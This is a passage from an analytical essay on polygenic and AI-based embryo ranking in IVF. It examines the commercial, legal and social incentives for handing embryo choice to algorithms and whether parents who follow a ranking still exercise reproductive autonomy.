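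A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog, the National Advertising Division, recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately predict which embryo will be the smartest. It also objected to claims about disease risk, height and eye colour, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Nucleus said it would appeal. Using the company's own figure of 19%, the score would rank the more able of two siblings first about 64% of the time. That is better than a coin toss, but a couple who relied on the score to find their brightest embryo would often choose the wrong one.

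### Parents who want to do the responsible thing

Vardit Ravitsky, president of the Hastings Center, told the Times that once a screening tool exists, using it "immediately becomes a societal expectation" and refusing it becomes a morally significant choice. She pointed to a large literature describing how people see women who decline prenatal testing as irresponsible. Orchid's founder, Noor Siddiqui, encourages that expectation, saying in a video that "it's going to become insane not to screen for these things."

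The prenatal research documents pressure to take a test. Parents may also feel pressure to follow a ranking of embryos, which is conjecture but a small extrapolation. *Polygenic risk scoring of human embryos* found press articles arguing that screening could reduce reproductive liberty, because selecting the best possible embryo might become a moral duty. For a couple who accept that duty, the ranking appears to settle the choice, and they would feel they had to justify choosing the third embryo on the list.

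Fear of regret could also lead parents to follow the ranking. In a 1982 example, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors who lost the same amount, one after switching shares and the other after keeping his. Most people expected the one who switched to feel worse. If clinics treat the top-ranked embryo as the normal choice, parents who choose another may expect to blame themselves for any later illness, while parents who accept it can blame bad luck or the company. Avoiding self-blame is the clearest motive for delegation itself, because it makes following the ranking more comfortable even for parents who could have understood it. Nobody appears to have measured this effect among couples choosing embryos.

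The early customers journalists have described took an active part in the decision rather than avoiding it. Simone and Malcolm Collins, who campaign for higher birth rates, made more than 40 embryos over seven rounds of IVF and had the last two batches scored. They sent the data to several companies and compared the results in a spreadsheet. They planned to transfer the embryos with the highest risk of serious disease last, to give researchers a few more years to find cures. But people who pay for an experimental product and give interviews about it are a poor guide to what later customers will do.

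Simone Collins also gave a reason to follow the scores. "At worst, we're randomly selecting embryos," she said, since that is what people do by default. She is right if the scores only change the order in which a couple use their embryos, but some couples use them to reject embryos. In a case study from Genomic Prediction, a couple with five chromosomally normal embryos decided to transfer none of them after seeing their scores, some of which showed raised risks of breast cancer. They eventually made 33 embryos in their attempt to have several children, and choosing at random would have spared them at least some of the extra rounds of IVF.

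### Competition between families

An advantage is positional when it matters only because others lack it. Suppose two families each have a child, and the two children compete for one place at a selective school, which goes to the child with the higher test score. Each family values the place at 100 units, and screening costs 5. If neither family selects an embryo for intelligence, each child has a 50% chance. If only one family does, its child gains the 5.4 points that Nucleus's figures imply for five embryos, enough to beat an unselected child about 60% of the time. The table gives each family's expected value after the cost of any screening.

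| | Family B does not select | Family B selects |
|---|---|---|
| **Family A does not select** | A 50, B 50 | A 40, B 55 |
| **Family A selects** | A 55, B 40 | A 45, B 45 |

Family A does 5 units better by selecting, whatever Family B does, and the same is true for Family B. If both select, each child again has a 50% chance, and both families have paid without gaining an advantage. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and neither family can avoid this outcome by deciding more carefully on its own.

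The dilemma depends on how well the score works. If the gain is 2.5 points, which is realistic once some embryos fail, the selected child wins only about 55% of the time. The extra chance is then worth about as much as the screening costs, so neither family has a clear reason to start. The dilemma also disappears for benefits that don't depend on being ahead of others. If both families lower their children's risk of diabetes, both children are better off, and the same is true of intelligence to the extent that people value it for its own sake.

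Competition between parents is so far only a forecast. The Economist, quoted by Grunberg in *Couples*, asks who would want to see their child "bested by genetically selected classmates", but there are still far too few screened children to make a noticeable difference in any school. If competition does arrive, it will encourage parents to test embryos more than to let software choose between them. A family that only wants the highest predicted IQ can rank the embryos by that score and doesn't need software to weigh one trait against another.

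### What people say in surveys

Many Americans are interested in this kind of advantage. Michelle Meyer and colleagues surveyed more than 6,800 of them in 2022 and published the results in *Science* the following year. Nearly four in ten said they were more likely than not to use polygenic screening if it raised their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. A majority had no moral objection to screening for either medical or non-medical traits.

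The Economist cites another survey, in which about three-quarters of Americans supported screening embryos for diseases and about a third supported it for other traits. The figures match those of Rémy Furrer and colleagues, who surveyed 1,435 American adults for a 2024 paper in *JAMA Network Open*. People can support a practice for others without wanting it themselves, and most respondents to such surveys will never have IVF. The Pulitzer Center reports that researchers who interviewed people closer to the decision also found enthusiasm among potential patients, but not among the doctors and other staff who would have to provide the service.

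None of these surveys appears to have asked whether people would let software choose for them. The results are evidence of demand for testing, but people may want the test so that they can make the choice themselves. A useful survey would show people a ranked list of five embryos and ask whether they would take the first, ask for the reasons behind the order, or change the weights used in the ranking. It could also tell half of them that the clinic normally transfers the top embryo, and check whether fewer people in that half ask for reasons.

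### What clinics gain

Clinics earn money from embryo testing even if no one follows the results. The University of Michigan Center for Reproductive Medicine charged $2,496 to biopsy a patient's embryos, and the testing laboratory's fees were extra (*Genetic Testing of Embryos*, 2024). In an ASRM talk, a speaker told clinics that selling genetic tests for one fixed fee was likely to be profitable, and that they could also charge for coordinating the service.

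A clinic gains much more when a fertile couple choose IVF for the sake of screening, because they bring it a whole course of treatment they would otherwise not have had. In Nucleus Genomics' *Beverly Hills Fertility Becomes First Clinic to Join Nucleus IVF+ Network* (2025), the clinic's co-founder said she was most excited about helping patients "beyond those struggling with infertility".

Staff time and standardisation favour delegation more directly, because a clinic saves nothing if an embryologist still checks each case from the beginning. Image-based ranking saved only about three minutes per patient. A laboratory built around automation could save far more. In July 2026 the clinic group IVI RMA (2026) and Conceivable Life Sciences announced plans for what they called the first automated IVF laboratory in the United States. Whether such a laboratory would also choose the embryo without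 review is still conjecture.

Published success rates could encourage clinics to adopt some embryo rankings and avoid others. American clinics report their results to the federal government, and patients compare them. A clinic that transfers its most promising embryos first will have a better success rate per transfer, even if its patients end up with the same number of children, so it has a reason to adopt any image-based ranking that works. A polygenic ranking could lower that rate by placing an embryo with a low risk of heart disease above one more likely to implant. A failed transfer would count against the clinic immediately, while any benefit to a child's heart would come decades later. There is no good evidence yet that clinics choose their software for this reason.

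Fear of lawsuits appears in research with clinic staff. One provider quoted by the Times wondered what would happen if parents chose embryos that were supposed to be "tall, beautiful and smart" and the children turned out otherwise. That fear discourages clinics from offering trait selection. Once a clinic offers it, the same fear may discourage doctors from arguing with the ranking. If a doctor talks a couple out of the top embryo and the child becomes ill, the couple can blame the doctor. A doctor who says nothing is harder to blame, because the company produced the ranking and the parents signed off on the choice.

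No court appears to have ruled on who is responsible for a disappointing polygenic choice, so this reasoning is speculative. Lawyers have so far shown more interest in the companies. The plaintiffs' firm ClassLawDC is examining whether Nucleus and Orchid overstated the accuracy of their scores, according to its notice *Nucleus and Orchid Embryo Testing Investigation*. A clinic that selected embryos automatically would give up the protection of the parents' signature, so it has a strong reason not to delegate the choice fully.

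### What companies gain

Orchid charges for each embryo and Nucleus for each couple, so both earn money from testing whether or not parents follow the ranking. A firm that charges by the embryo would earn more if couples made more embryos. Michael Christensen, when he was chief executive of Heliospect Genomics, told an undercover investigator from the British campaign group Hope Not Hate about a future in which couples would make thousands of embryos from laboratory-grown eggs and transfer those with the best ratings.

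Companies also try to increase demand. Nucleus's subway posters in New York read "IQ is 50% genetic" and "Height is 80% genetic". These figures describe how much of the variation between people comes from genes. By the company's own account, its genetic score captures far less, about 19% for cognitive ability and 43% for height between siblings. The transit authority rejected the slogans "Have a girl" and "Have a boy". The company also sells a cheek-swab test to couples who have not yet tried to conceive. Nucleus Genomics' *Nucleus and Legacy Partner to Help Families Decide If IVF is Right* (2026) promotes the test as a way to help couples decide between natural conception and other routes, one of which leads to the company's embryo service. The same release claims that the company's embryo analysis is becoming "a new standard of care". Eight months earlier, ASRM's committees had concluded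 that clinics should not use polygenic screening yet.

Companies have a commercial reason to favour delegation, because a single number is easier to sell than a table of risks that parents find hard to use. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says the difficulty for parents lies in "taking complex and probabilistic information into account", and SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* presents the longevity index as part of the company's answer. Keeping the index's weights secret also stops rivals from copying it.

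Regulation gives companies a reason to rank embryos without recommending one. TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics launches embryo IQ and disease screening* (2025) summarises an interview in which Sadeghi argued that predictions of height and IQ fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's authority over medical devices because they diagnose nothing. The digest adds that Nucleus makes no recommendation about which embryo to implant and calls this its clearest regulatory line. The demonstration website lets users set their own trait preferences. Sadeghi also says couples should have "complete agency" over their embryos' data, and a company that promises this can't easily advertise that it will choose the child. The likely result is a ranking that guides the choice nearly as much as a recommendation would, while the company can say that it made none.

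### Insurers and employers

American insurers rarely cover embryo testing, even in plans that pay for IVF, according to *How much does genetic embryo testing really cost?*, a page by Gaia Family, which sells fertility finance. No public evidence suggests that an insurer or employer has told anyone which embryo to transfer. Either could gain influence by paying for a test only if the couple uses an approved index, but this is speculation.

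A private insurer has little financial reason to pay for embryo screening. Screening five embryos could lower a 30% risk of type 2 diabetes to about 21% if every embryo could lead to a birth. At Nucleus's price of $8,999, each case prevented would cost about $100,000, and the insurer would wait perhaps fifty years for the saving. At an interest rate of 3%, a dollar saved in fifty years is worth 23 cents today. For type 1 diabetes, where the absolute reduction is 0.12 percentage points, the cost would be about $7.5 million per case. One test covers many diseases, so assigning its full price to a single disease overstates the cost per case prevented. But few Americans keep the same insurer for fifty years, so most of the savings would go to later insurers rather than the one that paid for the test.

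An employer has even less to gain from an employee's child being healthier at sixty, since that child will probably never work there. It might still pay for embryo screening to attract staff. That would increase testing, but the employer would have no reason to care which embryo a couple chose.

### States, and the argument about China

A state with a public health service has a better financial case for embryo screening than an insurer, because it pays for the same people all their lives. Simone and Malcolm Collins argue that widespread screening would reduce spending on heritable disease. Yet Britain, which has such a service, bans polygenic screening despite the possible savings, as do several other European countries.

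Ranking embryos by cost could also lead to recommendations that hardly anyone wants. According to a 2022 paper cited by the Times, choosing female embryos would reduce the risk of schizophrenia, heart disease, stroke and diabetes more than polygenic selection does. A health ministry that considered only expected cost might therefore recommend female embryos to all parents.

In *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming*, published in The New Atlantis, Bill Drexel argues that the greater danger comes from rivalry with China. He expects AI to greatly improve genetic prediction and IVG to supply embryos in industrial quantities, which together would allow "designer babies by overproduction and precision selection". China has strong AI researchers, large collections of genetic data and a government with different ethical standards, so he thinks it could shape the world's norms unless the United States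 acts first.

Drexel gives strong evidence that the Chinese state has overridden people's reproductive decisions. It forced abortions under the one-child policy, and he describes forced abortion, sterilisation and birth control among the Uyghurs. He has much weaker evidence that the state wants software to rank embryos. The 2021 five-year plan aims to "improve the quality of the birth population", but Chinese officials commonly use that phrase for preventing birth defects. He cites a Reuters investigation that found BGI, the country's leading genomics company, developed its prenatal test with the army, but such tests look mainly for chromosomal conditions such as Down's syndrome. BGI also studied the genetics of IQ, but the quotations he gives date from 2014 and he names no resulting product.

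The case of He Jiankui, who made the first gene-edited babies in 2018, is evidence for both sides. A party newspaper praised the experiment at first, and the state then imprisoned him. Drexel also notes that China has 30 million more men than women. Parents who wanted sons made many of the choices behind this gap themselves, under a state limit on births. The gap is a warning about private preferences and public policy acting together, but it came from ultrasound and abortion rather than a state ranking of embryos.

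Shine's *Embryo genetic screening is commercial, and for the rich*, from a Shanghai newspaper, criticises the American market for scoring and pricing births. One commentary can't show what the Chinese government intends. Public money for polygenic screening, or an official index that clinics had to use, would be much better evidence for Drexel's fear.

Countries would also gain less from competing than the rhetoric suggests. About 2.6% of American babies are born through IVF. If each gained 5 IQ points, the average for that year's births would rise by about 0.13 points, and the children would reach the workforce in the 2050s. Governments might still act out of fear that a rival is ahead, which would put them in the same position as the two families competing for one school place. If a state set the weights and required clinics to follow them, parents would lose control to officials, and the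 software would only carry out the policy.

### What holds people back

For most couples, the expected gain is too small to justify the expense and discomfort. At the prices above, a fertile couple would pay about $35,000 for a round of IVF, a biopsy and Orchid's analysis of five embryos. The woman would also have to take hormones and undergo egg collection, and the treatment might produce no embryos to rank. In the cohort described earlier, a third of couples had no embryos to biopsy, and the rest had about two with normal chromosomes. With two embryos and Nucleus's claimed accuracy, the expected gain is 2.6 IQ points, and less if one of them fails.

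Doctors' disapproval adds to this. ASRM advises against clinical use of polygenic screening, and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics concluded in 2024 that it had no proven clinical benefit. Live Science notes that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before companies may use it on embryos. Anneke Lucassen, a professor of genomic medicine at Oxford, told the Times that choosing an embryo on such incomplete information was about as likely as a coin toss to give the desired outcome. That understates the accuracy of the better scores if it refers to ranking two siblings, but it is a fair warning to parents who expect to know how a particular child will turn out.

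Doctors' disapproval of embryo scoring can reduce testing without making the couples who do test rely less on the algorithm's choice. Herasight's *ImputePGTA* advertises predictions of IQ and disease from the routine chromosome test that clinics already run, so a couple can obtain scores even if their doctor won't help. If doctors also refuse to discuss the results, the couple may be left with only the company's report and ranking. Genomic Prediction's clients must at least have genetic counselling, but a counsellor independent of the seller would be better placed to tell them that the gap between the first- and second-ranked embryos is too small to matter.

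The Catholic Church opposes IVF itself, and many other Christians object to discarding embryos, so a better explanation of the scores would not satisfy them. Many disability-rights advocates object to what selection implies about people who live with the conditions. In 2023, when the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium accused Orchid of using its data, the group's founder said its research was meant to help people with mental illness, and had never aimed to stop them from being born. Orchid denied using the data.

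The press has been wary too. *Polygenic risk scoring of human embryos* examined articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 36.8% were negative and only 8.8% positive. This distrust discourages people from handing over the choice as well as from testing, since people who suspect a score are more likely to question it. But it may not last once people know families who have used the service and have healthy children. Most children are healthy at five whichever embryo their parents chose, so almost every customer will seem to have chosen well.

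### Keeping the signature and losing the choice

Clinics charge for the biopsy and companies for the analysis, so both have a financial incentive to promote testing. Competing families would gain from a better score whether they or a program picked the embryo. If these were the only incentives, screening could become common while parents still made the choice themselves.

Delegation relieves people of blame, is convenient and saves staff time, and these incentives grow stronger as screening spreads to people with less patience for statistics than the first customers had. Lawsuits and regulation discourage its most visible forms, because neither clinics nor companies want to be responsible for choosing the child. A plausible result is that the software ranks the embryos, the doctor offers no opinion and the parents sign for the first on the list. This is formally the second of the five levels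 of delegation, but in practice it could work like the fourth, in which the top embryo goes ahead unless someone objects. Clinics could detect this early by recording how often couples choose any embryo other than the first and whether they can say why.

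## Whether parents who follow an algorithm still choose

A couple who approve the first embryo on a ranked list have used their legal right to decide, even if they can't say why that embryo came first. But they may not have exercised reproductive autonomy, which requires an informed decision of their own. People usually consult doctors, relatives or clergy about such decisions, and few would say that doing so takes away their autonomy. Anyone who objects to relying on software therefore has to explain how it differs from relying on people.

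### The argument that delegation is abdication

Suter offers the most developed explanation. Her target is the generic algorithm, and her reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. Embryo selection is meant to give parents more choice, and informed consent and genetic counselling both assume that people will make reproductive decisions themselves.
2. Choosing between embryos with different mixtures of risks takes value judgements as well as facts.
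3. A generic algorithm uses the same weights for every family, so its value judgements are not the parents' own.
4. The weights are largely hidden, so parents can't tell where they would disagree with them.
5. The result looks like a medical finding, so parents have little reason to suspect that it contains anything to disagree with.
6. Parents who transfer the embryo that a generic algorithm picks have therefore handed the decision to whoever set the weights.

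Suter does not object to putting preferences into numbers. Anyone who tests embryos to choose between them already prefers some to others, with or without a formula. She also accepts that an individualized algorithm might apply parents' values more consistently than the parents could. But the algorithm could do this only if parents know their values and can state them, and she expects more people to fall back on a generic algorithm as these systems become more elaborate.

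The premise that the weights are hidden is only partly true of the indexes on sale, since Genomic Prediction has published its formula. But customers who never look at the formula still don't know the weights, and a number labelled "health score" gives them no reason to look.

### Deciding how to decide

Suter considers the reply that choosing to use a generic algorithm is itself "a decision about how to decide". People often make such decisions, as when an investor buys an index fund to avoid picking shares, or friends who can't agree on a restaurant toss a coin. In 1999 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called these second-order decisions, and argued that they can be a sensible way to reduce the burden of deciding.

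The reply works for some couples. Suppose a couple read that Genomic Prediction's index weights each disease by how many years it takes off a person's life. They think a long life is a reasonable aim, don't want to argue about whether depression is worse than diabetes, and agree in advance to take the top embryo. They couldn't recalculate the ranking, but they know what they asked for and why. Now suppose another couple receive the same index as part of a package, assume it measures health in general, and transfer the embryo it ranks first. They have also decided how to decide, but they misunderstood the method they chose.

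The reply therefore shows that following a generic algorithm isn't always abdication. It doesn't apply to parents who know nothing about the algorithm's weights, because the decision to follow an algorithm can be as uninformed as any other. Such a mistake is also unusually hard to correct in embryo selection. An investor can check a fund's returns after a year and move the money, but parents might wait fifty years to see whether their child develops heart disease, and even then they couldn't compare that child with the people the other embryos would have become.

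### Leaving it to chance

Another reply is that people who conceive through sex give up far more control. Suter notes that if embryo selection became normal, conceiving through sex might look like the true abdication, because it leaves the outcome to chance. Anomaly (2018) argues in *Defending eugenics* that "rolling the genetic dice" becomes harder to justify as genetic knowledge improves. He was then at Duke University and has since joined Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection.

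The reply is correct about outcomes. Parents who follow a ranking have at least as much influence over their child's genes as they would by conceiving naturally, and a little more if the scores contain any information. But the abdication argument is about whose values settle the choice. A couple who follow a company's index adopt the company's view of how bad schizophrenia is compared with diabetes, whereas drawing lots among five embryos would not hand the decision to anyone, because chance has no values. The political philosopher Philip Pettit makes a related distinction between obstacles such as bad weather, which limit what people can do without putting them under anyone's power, and another person's unchecked power over their choices, which he argues makes them unfree even if that person uses it kindly.

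Most IVF patients already have their embryos and could read the reports themselves, so following the index should be compared with doing that, not with conceiving through sex. The index may spare them some difficult deliberation, and they may reasonably want that, but they would be accepting someone else's judgment of how much each result should count. The randomness of conception through sex doesn't show whether that trade is worthwhile.

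### What parents need before they can delegate

Parents who delegate the choice to an algorithm must understand what they are agreeing to, but not every detail. A patient can consent to a heart operation without knowing how to perform one, provided she knows its purpose, its risks and the alternatives. Parents who use a ranking likewise need to know what it is meant to maximise, which conditions it leaves out, and how large the expected difference is between the first embryo and the next.

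Patients often lack this knowledge. *Molecular Genetics and Reproductive Genomic Medicine in Cleft Lip and Palate*, a 2026 review, reports that they often think a relative reduction in risk means the disease has been eliminated. A couple who believe this have consented to something the clinic can't provide. *Prenatal genomics and autism* adds that presenting a weak prediction as a basis for reproductive decisions can undermine the autonomy it is supposed to serve. More information doesn't always help, because it can keep a couple from realizing that they are guessing, which they would know if they drew lots.

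Distress makes the problem worse. *Algorithmic Prognostication in Female Oncofertility Counseling* examines software that advises women with cancer on preserving their fertility, often soon after diagnosis and under time pressure. In those conditions, a number can look neutral and final even though it is based on incomplete data and debatable assumptions. The paper says such results should be presented as conditional information rather than recommendations. IVF patients usually have more time, but many receive the embryo report after years of disappointment and may be just as ready to accept a definite answer.

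Parents also need a delegate whose aims are roughly the same as theirs. Nearly all IVF patients want a pregnancy, as do their embryologists, so delegating an image-based ranking is fairly easy to defend. They are much less likely to agree on how to weigh Alzheimer's disease against breast cancer. The same degree of reliance can therefore be harmless with software that ranks embryos from images but troubling with software that weighs disease risks. Image-based software can still raise a question of values. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* (Koplin, Johnston and colleagues, 2024) points out that it might favour features that patients would not want to affect the choice, such as an embryo's sex.

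The parents should also be able to question the result. Being able to change the weights would help most of them more than an explanation of the arithmetic. If they double the weight on Alzheimer's disease and the same embryo still comes first, they can be more confident in the ranking. If a different embryo does, the ranking depends on a value judgement that they need to make themselves.

Finally, parents need a real option to refuse, which they don't have if nobody tells them that the clinic uses software. The case for not telling them, as Koplin and colleagues describe it, is that patients have already agreed to let the clinic select an embryo, and that doctors don't disclose every tool they use or every conversation with a colleague. But some patients object strongly to AI in something as intimate as reproduction. Koplin and colleagues compare them to Jehovah's Witnesses, whose refusal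 of blood transfusions doctors respect without sharing their beliefs. Since the stakes are lower with software than with a transfusion, Koplin and colleagues see no good reason to override a strong objection to it.

If a clinic has no embryologist available to grade embryos by eye, its patients can refuse the algorithm only by going elsewhere. Koplin and colleagues ask whether clinics have a moral duty to keep human assessment available. If they do, they must also keep their embryologists in practice. The loss of skill in grading by eye, which is a concern for laboratories, would also reduce patients' freedom to refuse the algorithm.

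### A doctor, a relative and a formula

Suter argues that when people let someone else make an important decision for them, they normally choose someone with special knowledge of them and their circumstances. The table compares two such people with a company's generic formula.

| | Doctor | Relative | Company's generic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the parents' values | Some, if they have talked | Usually good, but fallible | None |
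| Knowledge of the genetics | Varies | Usually little | As good as the scores |
| Duty to the parents | Professional duty | Family loyalty | Mainly a sales contract |
| Response to "why this one?" | Can explain and reconsider | Can explain and reconsider | Only what the company discloses |
| Interest in the outcome | May earn fees from the treatment | Will know the child | The company earns money from the ranking |

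Suter may overestimate how well other people know us. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 studies in which relatives and other surrogates guessed what treatment a patient would want in hypothetical situations. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. None of the studies involved embryos, but they suggest that a sister's advice is valuable for more than its accuracy. She can ask what is worrying the couple, change her mind when they answer, and be there when the child is born. A fertility doctor who has met a couple three times may know less about their preferences than a good questionnaire would reveal.

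A formula designed by doctors would remove some of the commercial motive, since doctors have a duty to their patients. But Suter thinks patients could find it even harder to resist, because they would see it as the medically responsible choice. Medical training can't establish how many years of arthritis are as bad as one year of dementia. Genetic counsellors have generally avoided telling clients what they would do in the client's place, because the right reproductive choice differs between people. A professional body that published one set of weights would abandon that restraint. Suter adds that it would also remind people of the period when geneticists campaigned for eugenic policies.

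This comparison favours dividing the work. A company can estimate the risks better than a relative could, while the parents decide how much each risk matters with someone who knows them or has a duty to them. Suter's argument has little force against a couple who do this, even if they then let software do all the arithmetic.

### Machine paternalism

Paternalism means acting in someone's best interests against their expressed preference. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* calls it soft when the person lacks the capacity or information to judge well, and hard when the person is competent and informed. Medicine has spent decades moving away from hard paternalism. The paper warns that AI could bring paternalism back, because a system that recommends treatment may rely on its programmers' values instead of the patient's.

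The standard example comes from cancer care. McDougall's *Computer knows best?* (2019) examines IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended, and ranked them by how long patients survived free of disease. A patient with terminal cancer might prefer comfort to a few more months of life, but her doctor would consider that preference only after the software had ranked the options. McDougall argues that a patient's values should shape the ranking from the start, and calls for "value-flexible" systems, which are close to what Suter calls individualized algorithms.

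The embryo indexes on sale repeat Watson's choice of value, perhaps because length of life is easier to count than happiness or independence.

A ranking is advice that patients and doctors remain free to reject, which is one objection to McDougall and distinguishes present practice from automatic selection. But a patient who sees the ranking first has to find reasons to depart from it. If she states her priorities first, she can use them to judge the ranking. Asking for those priorities beforehand takes one conversation and would address much of McDougall's concern.

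The embryo indexes apply someone else's values without telling the parents, which is a more accurate complaint than paternalism. Their makers don't override an expressed preference, because they never ask for one, and they act partly for profit. Staff at the English clinics that Geampana and Perrotta observed came closer to paternalism when they withheld software scores to avoid confusing patients. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* notes that many publications mention the idea but few analyse it in depth. One definition it quotes covers independent decisions by AI with little or no patient participation, which would fit fully automatic embryo selection but not a ranked list.

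### Interpretable software and opaque embryologists

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches a result. Most image-based embryo software uses black-box models, which are too complex for this. Koplin and colleagues note that the few earlier ethical analyses of embryo assessment recommend interpretable models. One of these analyses is a 2021 paper by Afnan, Rudin, Savulescu and colleagues.

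One reason for this demand is that a doctor who can't explain a score can't help a patient weigh it, which weakens informed consent. Errors, bias and the causes of failures are also easier to find when people can see how a model produces its scores. Software can generate explanations for a black box afterwards, often by building a simpler model that imitates it. But Koplin and colleagues warn that these approximations don't truly explain what happened inside the original.

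The philosopher Alex John London, whom Koplin and colleagues discuss, thinks accuracy should take priority over explanation. Doctors prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without understanding how it works, because trials have shown that it is effective. If an opaque model would give patients better results than an interpretable one, rejecting it would harm them for the sake of an explanation. In embryo selection, accuracy and interpretability may not conflict. *A brief history of artificial intelligence embryo selection* reports emerging evidence that black-box models have done worse than more interpretable ones. Trials also support the use of lithium, whereas the main published trial of deep-learning embryo selection could not show that the software was as good as standard grading.

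Requiring software to be interpretable may also be a double standard, because embryologists can't fully explain their judgements either, and people often invent reasons for a decision after making it. An embryologist's explanation may therefore be no more faithful than a software heat map. Embryologists' grading also varies with where they trained and who taught them. But a clinic can get a second opinion from an embryologist who trained elsewhere, while another copy of the same program will repeat the same mistake. Software therefore needs an outside check, either an interpretable model or a good independent test.

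Polygenic indexes show that interpretability alone is not enough. A polygenic score is a simple sum that anyone could follow in principle, but nobody would learn much from reading 7.3 million terms. Embryologists need explanations to catch errors, whereas parents need to know what value judgements the algorithm contains. Parents could reasonably accept a black box that predicts pregnancy if good trials supported it. They have more reason to object to an index with secret disease weights, even though its arithmetic is much simpler, because those weights are value judgements.

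Some critics go further and say that letting AI choose embryos dehumanises reproduction. Koplin and colleagues reject this charge. They argue that the software makes no judgement about patients, and that most people don't think an early embryo is owed the respect due to a person. Even if embryos deserve some special respect, an embryologist also picks them by their appearance under a microscope, so using a program instead is no less respectful. Readers who believe that embryos are persons will not accept this, but they would also object to the embryologist's choice. The argument works less well for a generic disease index, which is built on the assumption that all patients have the same priorities. The complaint that medical AI fails to account for what is particular about each patient is stronger there.

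### Who answers for a wrong ranking

Suppose a couple have three embryos, and their clinic freezes only those that its software scores above a cutoff. The lighting in the clinic's new incubator differs from the lighting in the software's training pictures, so one healthy embryo gets a low score. The embryologist thinks it looks fine, but the software has outperformed her in the clinic's own checks, so she follows it and discards the embryo. The couple transfer the other two and both fail. If each embryo had a 40% chance of leading to a birth, discarding one lowered the couple's chance of having a child from 78% to 64%.

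It may be hard to find anyone to blame. The programmers did not write a rule about lighting, since the network adjusted itself to its examples, and the embryologist followed a system that seemed more reliable than she was. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a bad outcome that nobody can fairly be blamed for. A common remedy is to call the software a decision aid and leave the embryologist responsible. Koplin and colleagues object that if the software consistently outperforms her, she may have a duty to defer to it, and it would be perverse to blame her for doing so.

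The software's better average record is a reason for the embryologist to defer to it only when she has no relevant information that the software lacks. If she had noticed that the new pictures were unusually dark, she should have spoken up. The clinic would be at fault if it had installed the incubator without testing the software again, and so would the manufacturer if it knew about the lighting problem and kept quiet. A true gap in responsibility remains only if everyone took reasonable care, and medicine already has such outcomes, which people call bad luck.

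Koplin and colleagues also report two views that favor accepting some gaps in responsibility. One is that some gaps are welcome because people are too quick to blame each other. The other is that better results for patients would be worth an occasional gap, which requires software that produces better results. Koplin and colleagues also mention the alternative of sharing responsibility in advance among everyone involved. In this example, that could mean agreeing who must test the software again whenever the clinic changes its equipment.

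A wrong polygenic ranking is harder to recognise. If a child from the top-ranked embryo develops type 1 diabetes, the ranking may still have been sound, because a low risk is not zero. It is also hard to say that the ranking harmed the child, who would never have existed if the parents had chosen another embryo. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The parents could complain that the company misled them. But if the company calculated everything correctly using weights the parents would have rejected, the parents transferred the wrong embryo by their own standards even though nobody made a technical mistake.

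### Does a right to choose include a right not to?

The law professor John Robertson defended what he called procreative liberty, the freedom to have children or avoid having them. *Pushing the boundaries* quotes his reason, that reproduction is central to personal identity, meaning and dignity. He thought the state could limit this freedom only to prevent substantial harm. *Reconceiving Reproduction* explains that he and the philosopher John Harris placed the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

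It is less clear whether this liberty covers choosing traits. Robertson (2012) treated this as a question still to be examined. In a talk described in University of Virginia School of Law's *Custom-made Kids Likely in the Future, Robertson Predicts*, he said some right to select characteristics would have to follow, since society already lets parents test a fetus for serious disease. *From Public Eugenics to Private Eugenics* treats selecting traits unrelated to health as the point still in dispute.

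Any right parents have to choose an embryo presumably includes the right to choose carelessly or to follow a formula, just as voters may support a party without reading its manifesto. But *Pushing the boundaries* separates liberty from autonomy. A person needs liberty to make any reproductive choice, but she can have it and still not make a choice of her own. Robertson protects reproduction because having a child may be central to a couple's identity. That reason gives less support to delegated choices than to others, because it is hard to see how the weight a company assigns to gout could be central to a couple's identity.

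Robertson treats reproductive liberty mainly as a right against interference. *Free to Decide* contrasts this traditional view with a positive right to reproductive choice, which requires more than leaving people alone. On the positive view, a clinic could fail a couple by giving them a ranking without helping them understand it, even if nobody had restricted their choice.

### Must good parents obey the best predictor?

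In 2001 the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed the principle of procreative beneficence. As *Parental Selective Reproduction* quotes it, parents who could have any of several children should pick the one "expected to have the best life", or one whose prospects are no worse than any other's, using whatever relevant evidence they can get. Many articles discuss the idea. *Mapping ethical, legal, and social implications (ELSI) of preimplantation genetic testing (PGT)* counted 95 on choosing "the best" children, nearly a fifth of those it reviewed.

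The principle might seem to leave parents no choice but to follow an algorithm. An accurate predictor provides relevant information, so parents who ignore it choose on worse evidence. If the predictor ranks one embryo first, they should apparently transfer that one.

The last step is a mistake because predicting diseases is not the same as judging how well a life will go, which is what the principle is about. Parents who accept the principle have a reason to take good risk estimates seriously. They have no similar reason to accept the weights a company gives to each disease, since geneticists are not experts on how much an illness spoils a life. Savulescu could endorse a couple who used the company's probabilities but chose the embryo ranked third, if they had thought carefully about what makes a life go well.

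The principle also gives parents a moral reason rather than an absolute duty, and that reason weakens as the expected difference between the embryos shrinks. With five embryos and the R² of 0.10 used earlier, choosing the embryo with the lowest score would cut a 30% disease risk to about 21%, and choosing the next lowest would cut it to about 26%. For a disease with a 1% risk, the figures are about 0.4% and 0.7%. A couple could decide that the gap of five percentage points in the first example matters and still give other considerations more weight.

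Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued that people have reason to accept an authority when they would do better by obeying it than by relying on their own judgement. He made an exception for matters in which it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. That exception probably does not cover predicting which embryo will implant, so a patient has good reason to defer to software with proven accuracy. It is much more likely to cover deciding what kind of life to hope for in a child, even if software could predict disease perfectly.

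### Objections from the child's side

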